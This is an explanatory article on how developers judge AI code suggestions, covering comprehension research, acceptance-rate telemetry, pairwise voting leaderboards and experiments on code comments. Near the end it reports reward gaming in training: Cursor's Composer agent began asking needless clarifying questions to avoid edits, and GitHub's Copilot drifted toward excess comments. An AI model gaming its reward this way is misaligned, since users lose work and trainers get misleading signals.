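# How developers judge whether AI-generated code is helpful, and when they accept it or ask for another attempt

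## What does it mean for a code suggestion to be helpful?

AI coding assistants write or change software at a developer's request. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and code and use them to generate more. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and similar products put these models in the developer's editor. A suggestion is anything the model proposes there, from the rest of a line to a change across many files. The developer decides what to do with it, often before running any code. Code can look right and still fail, so how well the developer judges a suggestion affects the resulting software.

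### Four forms of assistance

Inline completion is the oldest form. Editors have long completed names that already exist in a program. For example, once a developer has defined a function called `add_two_numbers`, typing `add_tw` brings up the rest. AI completion can also propose new code. In an example from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the developer types only the first line of that function and the assistant proposes its body, `return a + b`. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the developer presses Tab to accept the proposal or Escape to dismiss it, according to VS Code's *AI features cheat sheet*.

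With a prompted edit, the developer points to existing code and describes a change in words. The assistant returns the change as a diff, which marks the lines it would remove and add. Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot Edits?* describes a version in which a single request can change several files, and the developer accepts or rejects each change with a keystroke. In chat, which GitHub calls "ask mode", the developer asks a question and gets an answer that may contain code.

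An agent plans a task, edits files and runs commands over many steps with little intervention. According to GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes*, edit mode rewrites only the lines that the developer specifies, while agent mode also looks for related code elsewhere in the project, changes it, and applies its edits automatically.

Accepting a suggestion means different things in different tools. An inline completion enters the file only when the developer presses Tab, so doing nothing amounts to rejecting it. An agent in VS Code can save its edits straight to the project, where they stay unless the developer removes them. The "Keep" button, according to the VS Code documentation, only clears the "pending review" mark from edits already on disk, and stopping the agent does not undo finished work.

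Developers have moved quickly towards agents. In Stack Overflow (2026) surveys, the share of respondents who use agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. InfoQ (2026) reported that in March 2025 Cursor had 2.5 times as many users of tab completion as of agents. Its maker has since released a new interface, built from scratch, for managing several agents at once. Much of the older research on how developers judge AI code concerns inline completion, and its findings may not apply to agents.

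### What a developer can do with a suggestion

Six responses cover most of what happens next, although they look different from one form of assistance to another.

| Response | With an inline completion | With chat or an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Press Tab | Copy the code in, or keep the edits |
| Accept and edit | Press Tab, then change the code by hand | Keep the edits, then repair them by hand |
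| Reject | Press Escape or go on typing | Ignore the answer, or undo the edits |
| Regenerate | Call up an alternative completion | Send the same prompt again |
| Re-prompt | Reword the comment or code above the cursor | Send a changed prompt, or redirect the agent while it works |
| Abandon | Write the rest of the task without the assistant | Stop the agent and finish without it |

Regenerating can work because a model's output varies between runs. Re-prompting makes sense when the developer thinks the request caused the problem.

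Whether a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion doesn't reliably show what they think of the code. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions with GitHub Copilot and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. One label, "deferring thought for later", meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it afterwards. Programmers may also accept a suggestion just to read it, because Copilot at the time showed suggestions in a single colour and the editor's usual highlighting appeared only once the code was in the file. Rejections are also ambiguous, because Copilot's logs recorded one whenever the programmer kept typing something different, whether or not they had read the suggestion.

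### Seeming helpful, being correct and doing some good

People use "helpful" to mean at least three different things. One is perceived helpfulness, which is how useful a developer believes a piece of code to be, whether or not it works. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking 91 people to rate answers on a seven-point scale from "not helpful at all" to "very helpful".

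Code is correct if it does what the task requires, which researchers usually check by running tests. The standard score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated attempts passes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) notes that research on the quality of AI code has dealt mainly with this kind of correctness, measured when the code is generated. But the benefit to the finished work depends on whether the code gets into the project and stays there, whether other people can maintain it, and whether using the assistant took less effort than working without it.

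Correct code can still be unhelpful, as when an agent's bug fix passes every test but a colleague has already fixed the same bug. On GitHub, contributors submit changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests from agents and found that problems in the code itself, mostly failed builds or tests, accounted for only 22% of the rejections. Others duplicated existing work or added features that the maintainers did not want; one maintainer replied that the contribution "doesn't look like it belongs in our repo". In a sample of 306 rejected agent fixes, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 5.9% had been superseded by another change and 17.3% had been inactive. Some of the ignored code was presumably wrong as well, but nobody reviewed it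 far enough to find out.

Maintainers may also reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as if they were real contributions. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. They often objected to code quality, for example when code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke other code or did not solve the reported problem, so passing the tests was good evidence of correctness but did not guarantee it. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact share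 may not hold for current models.

The opposite case is code that is wrong but a useful start. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a generated function for counting even and odd numbers. The function fails its tests, but adding a call to `abs`, which drops the minus sign from a negative number, fixes it. Programmers still called it useful, and across the study they rated 42% of the failing code as at least somewhat useful. They seemed to be rating the work saved. Their scores for value followed the effort a repair would take (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than they followed perceived accuracy (0.87).

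The participants in that study, however, saw a correct solution next to the generated one, so they had a good chance of spotting the fault and seeing how small it was. A developer in an editor has no correct solution to compare against. If they miss the fault with negative numbers, the same function gives them a bug instead of a useful start. Whether a suggestion helps therefore depends heavily on how developers read code they did not write.

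### How programmers read unfamiliar code

Research on this question goes back to the 1970s, and two accounts from that period still organise it. Ruven Brooks described top-down reading in a 1978 essay and presented a fuller model in 1983. *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) sets out the steps. The reader guesses what the program does as soon as any information is available, and the program's name is usually enough to prompt a guess such as "this program produces invoices". The reader then breaks the guess into smaller ones until one is specific enough to check, and scans the code for what Brooks called beacons, visible details that signal a particular structure or operation. A typical beacon for sorting is a pair of loops containing a step that compares two values and swaps them. A beacon makes a guess more likely but doesn't prove it, since a swap can also be part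 of an "undo" feature.

Names and headings make strong beacons. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, showed 45 programmers single lines of code and asked how likely each was to come from a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The programmers rated the line that gave the function's name as the most likely. They also rated a line that computed a midpoint higher when its variables were called `mid`, `high` and `low` than when they were called `m`, `x` and `y`, although the computation was the same. Novices barely told the lines apart, so people appear to learn to read by beacons.

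Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer proposed in 1979 that programmers read code from the bottom up, by working out what a few statements do, treating them as one chunk, and joining chunks into larger ones until they understand the whole program. This is slower than top-down reading, but it doesn't require an initial guess.

In practice, developers read code both top-down and bottom-up. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995) combined the accounts into a single model, and *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) still summarises the evidence in their terms, with developers switching between the two depending on the task and context. Figl and colleagues add that readers tend to go top-down through familiar code and bottom-up through unfamiliar code, such as a snippet from a website.

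An AI suggestion does not fit neatly into either group, because the code is new to the developer but its purpose is familiar. The developer has just asked for the code, so they start with a guess about what it does. This probably pushes them towards reading it top-down, when reading it bottom-up would be safer.

### How a glance confirms a wrong guess

Brooks's model allows for a reader who guesses wrong, looks again and changes their mind. Tiemens thought this would be uncommon because people can rarely think of many alternative explanations for the same behaviour, so they are more likely to keep fitting the code to the guess they have. If a program prints numbers in ascending order, a reader who expects a sort will go on expecting one even after failing to find it.

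In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson found evidence that variable names can mislead professional developers. They took six short Java methods from widely used libraries, hid each method's name, and asked nine developers to work out what the methods did. Some saw the original variable names, while others started with single letters. The real names made people much faster on three of the methods, but seemed to hurt on one called `replaceChars`. That method replaces individual characters, each with its own substitute, but its parameter names, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, suggest an ordinary search-and-replace on a piece of text. Three of the four developers who saw the real names said within minutes that the purpose was clear and that they only needed to verify it. Two of them never gave up the wrong answer, while everyone who had started with single letters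 got it right. The numbers are tiny, and Avidan and Feitelson ran no statistical test on this method, but the result is hard to explain unless the names misled people.

The same experiment also found that a descriptive name can reveal behavior developers miss in the code, which matters for generated code. One method reversed part of an array up to, but not including, an end position, as a `- 1` in the code showed. All six developers who began without the variable names missed this until they saw a parameter named `endIndexExclusive`. One of them said, "From the start I saw the -1 but did not treat it right".

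*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) separates two steps that this developer treated as one. To recover from an AI system's bad choice, a person has to notice the choice and then judge it well, and people who lack the context to judge it fall back on assumptions. The developer had noticed the `- 1` but had no reason to stop and think about it.

### Two functions for the same task

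One task in the experiment by Figl and colleagues was to print the fourth most common word in an excerpt from *Romeo and Juliet*. Their snippets all gave the same or very similar results, so differences in rating came from presentation, not correctness. Commented code was rated higher. The following pair, invented for illustration, differs in both presentation and correctness.

```python
import re
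from collections import Counter

def print_fourth_most_common_word(text):
    """Print the fourth most common word in a text."""
    # Put the text in lower case and pick out the words
    words = re.findall(r"[a-z']+", text.lower())

    # Count the words and rank them, most common first
    ranking = Counter(words).most_common()

    # Print the word in fourth place
    print(ranking[4][0])
```

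```python
import re

def f(t):
    d = {}
    for w in re.findall(r"[a-z']+", t.lower()):
        d[w] = d.get(w, 0) + 1
    print(sorted(d, key=d.get, reverse=True)[3])
```

A reader probably notices the name of the commented function first, and it matches the request word for word. The description underneath repeats it. `Counter` and `most_common` are the beacons that someone looking for a word count would hope to find. The last line has a comment that mentions fourth place and code that contains a 4.

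But Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so `ranking[4]` is the fifth item. Given a text in which "a" occurs five times, "b" four times, "c" three times, "d" twice and "e" once, the commented function prints "e" instead of "d". On a long passage of Shakespeare, the reader could run the function and still miss the mistake, because the fifth most common word is likely to be as ordinary as the fourth.

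The function `f` gives a top-down reader almost no clues about what it does. They have to work it out from its parts: an empty dictionary, a loop that adds one to a word's count each time the word appears, and a list of the words in descending order of count. The `[3]` at the end may look like a mistake to someone looking for a 4, but it is correct, and `f` prints "d".

So a quick reader could easily rate the broken function as more helpful than `f`, and they might be partly right. Changing the 4 to a 3 fixes it, and a colleague who opens the file a year later will understand it at once, whereas a maintainer could reasonably send `f` back for its names alone. But the broken function only helps a developer who notices the 4 and counts to check it.

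## How is perceived helpfulness measured?

Researchers and companies treat several actions as signs that a developer found code helpful. A developer who liked the broken word-count function could give it a high rating, press Tab to accept it, vote for it over `f`, or leave a good review of the assistant that wrote it. These actions measure different things, and a developer can do any of them without running the code.

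### Ratings and reviews

The simplest method is to show people some code and ask them to rate it, as Figl and colleagues did with their seven-point scale. Because each score applies to a specific piece of code, researchers can vary one feature, such as the comments, and see whether the scores change. But raters in an experiment don't have to use the code afterwards, so they face no consequences if they misjudge it.

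Ratings of a whole tool are harder to interpret. Ansible Lightspeed, from Red Hat and IBM, writes code in Ansible, a language for automating the setup and running of computer systems. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar et al., 2024) analysed star ratings from 605 users. Of these users, 57% gave it four or five stars and 27% gave it one or two. But two-thirds of the negative comments came from people who couldn't get the tool to work because of problems with installation, login, the network or bugs. Only 16% were about poor suggestions. Red Hat could probably have raised the average rating by making the tool easier to install, without changing the code it generated.

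Store reviews are also a poor measure of how helpful developers find the generated code, because most of what people write in them is about other things. In *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled every topic raised in a random sample of 361 reviews of 32 AI extensions in the VS Code marketplace. The content of the suggestions accounted for about 14% of the mentions, more than any other single topic. The rest concerned things such as the interface, the price, crashes, the range of programming languages, or a general sense of getting more done.

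Reviewers mentioned the accuracy of suggestions 43 times, but buggy suggestions only four times. Accuracy here meant how well a suggestion matched what the user expected. Reviewers may have encountered few bugs, or they may have written their reviews before the bugs turned up, and the reviews don't show which.

Reviews have an advantage over questionnaires because researchers don't choose the topics. Lyu and colleagues found many complaints about redundant or incomplete suggestions and about price, topics mostly missing from earlier studies. They also found a possible difference by experience. Of 15 junior developers, 14 called their assistant helpful, while two of the five experienced developers said it had limited value. These groups are tiny and include only people who chose to write a review, so we can't conclude much from them about developers in general.

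### What the editor records

Telemetry avoids some of these problems because it covers every suggestion, including those nobody would bother to review. Five measures are common enough to define here.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | Anything that happens after the developer presses Tab |
| Retention | Accepted suggestions still in the file after a set time ÷ suggestions accepted | All the suggestions that the developer turned down |
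| Strong acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted and then kept without major edits ÷ suggestions shown | Wrong code that stays in the file |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by completion ÷ all characters written | Time spent reading suggestions that the developer didn't want |
| Cancel rate | Suggestions actively dismissed ÷ suggestions shown | Suggestions that the developer simply types past |

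Acceptance rate depends on whether it counts suggestions or lines of code. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sales-data company where over 400 developers had Copilot. Developers there accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were about 40% shorter than average. Satisfaction in the company's survey was 72%, so developers can be happy with a tool even when they reject most of its suggestions.

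Retention measures how much accepted code developers keep. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) checked accepted Copilot completions after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. A completion counted as "unchanged" if its text was identical to the original, and as "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance from the original (the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) was below 33%. After ten minutes, an average of 46% of a developer's accepted completions were unchanged and 76% were mostly unchanged.

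The result therefore depends heavily on the definition. Under a strict test, a renamed variable counts as a failure, while a loose test can miss a small edit that fixes a serious bug. In the word-count example, changing the 4 to a 3 replaces only one character, so the completion would still count as mostly unchanged.

Sahoo and colleagues combined acceptance and retention in what they called the strong acceptance rate. A suggestion counts only if it meets four conditions:

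1. The user accepts it.
2. The user doesn't delete it afterwards.
3. The user edits less than half of it.
4. The user leaves its critical parts alone. In Ansible, the critical part is the name of the module, which determines what action the code performs.

They applied this to 3,910 people who had used Lightspeed on more than one day. These users received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938 of them, an ordinary acceptance rate of 65.9%. They then deleted 7,436 and rewrote at least half of another 2,713. In a further 306 they made smaller edits that included changing the module. That leaves 30,483 suggestions, or 49.1% of those shown.

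A quarter of the acceptances disappeared, mostly because users deleted the code. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some users accepted code just to read it properly, as Mozannar and colleagues had seen with Copilot, and then deleted it. An ordinary acceptance rate counts all of these lost acceptances as successes.

The fourth condition may be too strict. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, but in 346 of those they only replaced the full name with a shorter name for the same module. The original name was correct, and they just preferred the shorter one.

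Comparing acceptance rates between tools can also mislead. Ziegler and colleagues reported a rate of 27% for Copilot, far below Lightspeed's 66%. Sahoo and colleagues plausibly credit Lightspeed's specialised model, but some of the gap probably comes from when each tool offers code. Lightspeed does so only after the user has written a description of the task and pressed Enter, whereas Copilot also does so while the developer is typing and may not want any.

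*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) defines two other measures used by JetBrains, which makes several popular code editors. The main one is the ratio of completed code. If a developer's file gains 1,000 characters and completion supplied 300 of them, the ratio is 30%. Splitting one long suggestion into several short ones doesn't change the ratio, because the total number of characters is the same. As defined, though, the ratio counts characters that the developer deletes a minute later.

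The cancel rate covers suggestions that the developer dismisses by pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. De Moor and colleagues exclude suggestions that the developer types past, because they think active dismissal is more likely to indicate frustration. The acceptance rate and the cancel rate therefore don't add up to 100%.

### The study that made acceptance rate a standard measure

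Companies were already counting acceptances before Ziegler and colleagues published their study in 2022, but later researchers cite that study when they use acceptance rate to measure helpfulness. All eight authors worked at GitHub. They wanted to know which measure from Copilot's usage logs best matched how productive developers felt.

Researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using Copilot's free technical preview and had agreed to receive messages. The paper's introduction gives 2,631 responses. The researchers matched 2,047 of these to usage logs from a four-week period, and the main correlation uses data from 1,780 developers. Respondents had a slightly higher acceptance rate than Copilot users as a whole, so people who liked Copilot were probably overrepresented.

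In the survey, developers rated 12 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". The other 11 covered job satisfaction, the quality of the developer's work, learning, and efficiency, including feeling less frustrated, staying "in the flow" and finishing repetitive tasks faster. Ziegler and colleagues averaged the 12 answers into a single score. Only one statement was about code quality, namely that the developer's code was better with Copilot than it would have been without it, and none was about whether the suggestions were correct.

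The researchers then compared the score with dozens of usage measures. A correlation of 1 would mean the score and a measure rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Usage measure | Correlation with the survey score |
|---|---|
| Accepted ÷ shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 30 seconds ÷ shown | 0.23 |
| Accepted per hour of activity | 0.21 |
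| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour of activity | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ accepted (retention) | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with how productive people felt, but only by a small margin, and the correlation was weak at 0.24. It accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in how productive people felt (0.24 squared is about 0.06). Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that the unexplained variation was considerable.

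The last row shows that developers who kept most of what they accepted felt no more productive than developers who soon changed or deleted it. Ziegler and colleagues hadn't expected this, but thought it made sense in hindsight, because a rough draft to tinker with can be more useful than a perfect but obvious line. That fits with what Dibia and colleagues found about failing code that was easy to repair. The data also fit another explanation, which is that people form an impression of the tool when they press Tab and don't revise it much when the code turns out badly.

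Ziegler and colleagues measured developers' perceived productivity, but didn't time their work or test their code. They warned that a higher acceptance rate might please developers without saving them time, and cited a small experiment in which people liked Copilot but didn't finish tasks measurably faster. They also noted that a developer with a faulty Tab key could accept 80% of suggestions without benefiting from them.

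Acceptance rate also depends on who is using the tool. Among users in the United States, the average was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during working hours on weekdays, but the time itself mattered very little. People who usually coded at weekends accepted more suggestions whenever they worked, perhaps because they had different projects. A company that compares two teams by acceptance rate could easily be measuring differences between the developers or their projects.

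The correlation between acceptance rate and perceived productivity was only 0.24, but later accounts overstated it. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a summary for the public, described a "stark difference" in acceptance rates between groups of users sorted by how useful they found Copilot. The groups' average rates can differ even when their members' rates overlap a great deal, as so weak a correlation implies they do. De Moor and colleagues write that acceptance rate "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity.

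The meaning of "acceptance rate" has also changed. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation*, cite the GitHub study and call acceptance rate "the best metric for measuring the helpfulness of the completions in practice". But they had no users to observe, so two doctoral students compared each completion with the original programmer's code and marked it as accepted if it matched or did the same job. The resulting rate, 46.7% for ordinary completions, measures correctness judged against a known answer, so it is hardly comparable with Copilot's 27%.

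### Votes between two suggestions

A pairwise preference asks developers which of two suggestions they would rather have. Many people would find this easier than deciding whether a suggestion deserves a 5 or a 6. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a VS Code extension that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The developer presses Tab for the top one or Shift+Tab for the bottom one, and the extension records the choice as a vote. Over three months, it collected 11,604 votes on 10 models from 1,642 people doing their own work.

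Researchers usually turn such votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model *i* a strength, written β<sub>i</sub>, and assumes that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

Suppose one model has a strength of 1.0 and another 0.5. Since e<sup>1.0</sup> is about 2.718 and e<sup>0.5</sup> about 1.649, the stronger model should win 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1.649), or 62%, of the votes between them. The result depends only on the gap between the strengths, so 3.0 and 2.5 would also give 62%. To build a leaderboard, researchers find the strengths that best fit the votes. *BigCodeArena* (2025), another leaderboard, uses the same formula on votes cast after people had run the code.

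A vote shows which of two completions a developer preferred, but not whether either was good. If both contain the same bug, one still wins. Copilot Arena also records nothing when the developer rejects both and keeps typing. A model could therefore top a leaderboard of ten even if developers rarely wanted any of the ten models' completions, and only the acceptance rate would reveal this.

Position also affects votes, as developers chose the top completion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues doubt that this was pure reflex, because developers took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion and nine to choose the bottom one. They had put the models in random order, so no model benefited overall. But a vote that depends on position is effectively a coin toss between the two models, and many such votes will pull the win probabilities towards 50%. This can make the models look more alike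 than they are, even if the ranking is right.

Developers also want different things, which makes helpfulness harder to measure. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had other people judge pairs of outputs that a developer had already voted on, with 30 pairs for each form of assistance. The majority agreed with the developer on 83% of inline completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of prompted edits. Guessing would give 50%. The percentages are rough with so few pairs, but around a third of votes on edits and chat seem to reflect something outsiders don't share or can't see. For example, the developer may know about a team convention.

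Companies would like to automate this measurement by using language models as judges. In the same study, the best of 13 automated judges agreed with developers' votes only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing would. The judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and newer models may do better. For inline completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code worked, and less to whether it was clear. Agreement with developers is therefore an odd standard for a judge if the aim is correct code.

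Votes also rank models differently than tests do. Chi and colleagues compared their Copilot Arena leaderboard with three benchmarks that give models set coding problems, and found correlations of −0.15 to 0.10. The correlation with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, where people compare chat answers, was 0.62. Developers may be rewarding something other than correctness, but the tasks also differed. The benchmarks mostly used short, self-contained problems, while Copilot Arena's users were working in real files, often for websites and servers. Each comparison included at most 10 models, so the correlations are imprecise, and they don't measure how often developers voted for code that failed.

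### When the measure becomes a target

All of these measures can become misleading once a company tries to improve them. Suppose an assistant shows a developer 200 suggestions and the developer accepts 60, or 30%. The company then adds a filter that hides the 100 suggestions it ranks as least promising, 10 of which the developer would have accepted. Each accepted suggestion contains 40 characters, and the developer needs 8,000 characters in total and types whatever the assistant doesn't supply.

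| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 200 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 60 | 50 |
| Suggestions turned down | 140 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |
| Ratio of completed code | 30% | 25% |

The filter has raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 50%, but the developer now gets less code from the assistant. The filter might still save time overall, because it has removed 90 unwanted suggestions. If each would have taken two seconds to read and dismiss, the developer saves 180 seconds. But if each of the 10 useful suggestions it also removed would have saved 20 seconds of typing, the developer loses 200 seconds. With slightly different times per suggestion, the filter would save time overall, and the acceptance rate would still be 50%.

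Ziegler and colleagues described another way to inflate the acceptance rate, which is to cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other. In the example, the developer would reject 140 first halves, accept 60, and then presumably accept the 60 second halves. The acceptance rate would be 120 out of 260, or 46%, for the same code. Ziegler and colleagues advised against treating acceptance rate as the only or final test of quality.

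JetBrains tested filtering like that in the earlier example with real users. De Moor and colleagues built two small models that use signals such as the developer's typing speed and recent actions. The "trigger" model controls whether the tool requests a completion, and the "filter" model controls whether it shows the result. They trained both on past behaviour, treating accepted completions as good examples and ignored or rejected ones as bad. They then compared groups of users with and without each model. The changes below are relative, so a 50% rise would take an acceptance rate from 30% to 45%.

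| Model and language | Users in the test | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

\* Not statistically significant.

As in the worked example, the filter raised acceptance rates, here by a third to a half, while the share of code that came from completion appeared to fall. The share fell in all three comparisons. None of these falls was statistically significant on its own, and the groups were small, but the much larger trigger test found a small fall that was significant.

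The filter may still be worth using, because it also removed code that wouldn't compile, and developers who had it dismissed fewer suggestions. But De Moor and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment didn't measure how long the developers' work took or whether it was correct. They point to METR's trial of early-2025 tools, in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. They doubt that customers will keep paying for tools that feel faster but slow them down.

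Cursor went further and trained its completion model directly on developers' responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method, which Cursor introduced in 2025. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

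$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because its expected reward is 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which has an expected reward of −0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and any further suggestions that might follow.

Cursor's editor handled over 400 million of these requests a day, and the company could release a new version of the model and collect responses to it within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if developers were otherwise working as before, they accepted about as many suggestions and rejected fewer. That is a better outcome than in the worked example, where the developer lost 10 useful suggestions to the filter.

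The reward still depends on whether the developer accepts the code, so a wrong suggestion they accept gets the same reward as a correct one. If developers accept code because of a reassuring name or comment, this kind of training could make the model produce more of them. Cursor hasn't reported this happening with Tab, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem in Copilot. An early attempt at reinforcement learning, which used a different reward, led to longer completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

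GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the file, and tests models by running the code they generate. It reported that its newer model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters.

Agents need different measures because many edit files without waiting for the user to press Tab to accept a suggestion. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on what users do after it acts. In a comparison of versions, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the project, and users were 3.1% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message.

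Even these signals could reward unhelpful behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. So the model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, which could have looked like carefulness to a user. The share of responses with any edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

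## Which features of code make developers rate it as helpful?

The experimental evidence is clearest for comments, which are notes to human readers that the computer ignores. Adding comments doesn't change whether the code works, so if developers rate the same code higher once it has them, they are responding to the explanation.

### Comments in a simulated forum

Figl and colleagues built an imitation of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with three threads about Python. The questions were how to write a guessing game, how to print the fourth most common word in a text, and how to handle exceptions, which are errors that occur while a program runs. Each thread had three answers, each with a short explanation followed by code. The 91 participants had to read all three answers and rate each one on the seven-point scale.

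In every thread, one answer had block comments, one had inline comments and one had none. A block comment takes up one or more whole lines, while an inline comment comes at the end of a line of code. The following invented example has a block comment.

```python
# Keep asking until the user enters a whole number.
# int() raises a ValueError if it can't convert the text,
# so the program reports the problem and tries again.
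while True:
    try:
        number = int(input("Enter a number: "))
        break
    except ValueError:
        print("That isn't a whole number.")
```

This is the same code with inline comments.

```python
while True:                      # repeat
    try:
        number = int(input("Enter a number: "))  # convert to a number
        break                    # stop asking
    except ValueError:           # not a number
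        print("That isn't a whole number.")
```

The researchers rotated the comment types among the snippets and shuffled the order of the answers, so no type benefited from better code or a better position. They also showed a randomly chosen group of participants a score beside each answer, as on the real site. The top answer always had 10, the second 3 and the last 0.

| Comments in the code | Mean rating by novices | Mean rating by experts |
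|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07 | 4.39 |
| Inline | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| Block | 5.60 | 5.48 |

Figl and colleagues analysed the ratings with a mixed model, a type of regression that accounts for some people rating more generously and some snippets being better than others. For novices, the model's baseline group, block comments added an estimated 1.51 points compared with no comments (p < 0.001), and inline comments added 0.62 points (p = 0.003). For experts, the estimated gains were 1.08 points for block comments (0.43 lower than for novices) and 0.71 points for inline comments (0.09 higher).

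Novices also preferred block comments to inline ones more strongly than experts did, by about 0.9 points compared with 0.4 (p = 0.042 for the difference). That fits a 1990 eye-movement study cited in the paper, in which novices looked at comments for longer than experts did. But the "experts" here were the 61 of 91 participants with at least two years of programming experience.

Comments have a large effect on ratings considering that the code itself stays the same, but they don't explain most of the variation. Comment type, experience, position and scores together accounted for about 10% of it. Including differences between participants and between snippets raised that to 30%, mostly because some participants gave higher ratings than others.

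Position and score are surface cues, features that can sway a judgement without bearing on whether the code works. Neither had a detectable effect on ratings. Moving an answer down one place changed its rating by an estimated 0.02 points (p = 0.777), and showing scores changed ratings by 0.00 (p = 0.997). Showing scores also didn't make the top answer stand out more. But the estimates aren't very precise and, judging by the p-values, scores could have opened a gap of up to about half a point between the first and third answers without the experiment detecting it.

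Other research has found that surface cues matter. Figl and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Van der Linden and colleagues in which details such as upvotes influenced which snippets developers chose, whether or not the snippets were secure. Copilot Arena's users also strongly favoured the top completion. The most likely reason for the difference is the task. Participants had only three answers and were told to read them all, so they had little need to rely on such cues, whereas someone choosing from a long thread at work might stop at the first answer with a high score.

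After the experiment, participants rated how important each element was to them when choosing an answer, from 0 to 100. They rated the explanation outside the code highest, at 69.6. Their ratings for block and inline comments didn't differ significantly, even though they had just given higher ratings to code with block comments. The 85 participants who had used the real Stack Overflow rated its "accepted answer" mark 67 on average and the answerer's reputation only 21. They also rated answer scores about as important as comments, so they may rely on scores more in practice than they did in the experiment.

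### Why the result may not carry over to AI code

The snippets in each thread all did much the same thing, so the experiment can't show whether a good comment would have raised the rating of broken code or made the fault harder to find. It also can't show whether the comments helped participants understand the code, because no one had to use the code or answer questions about it.

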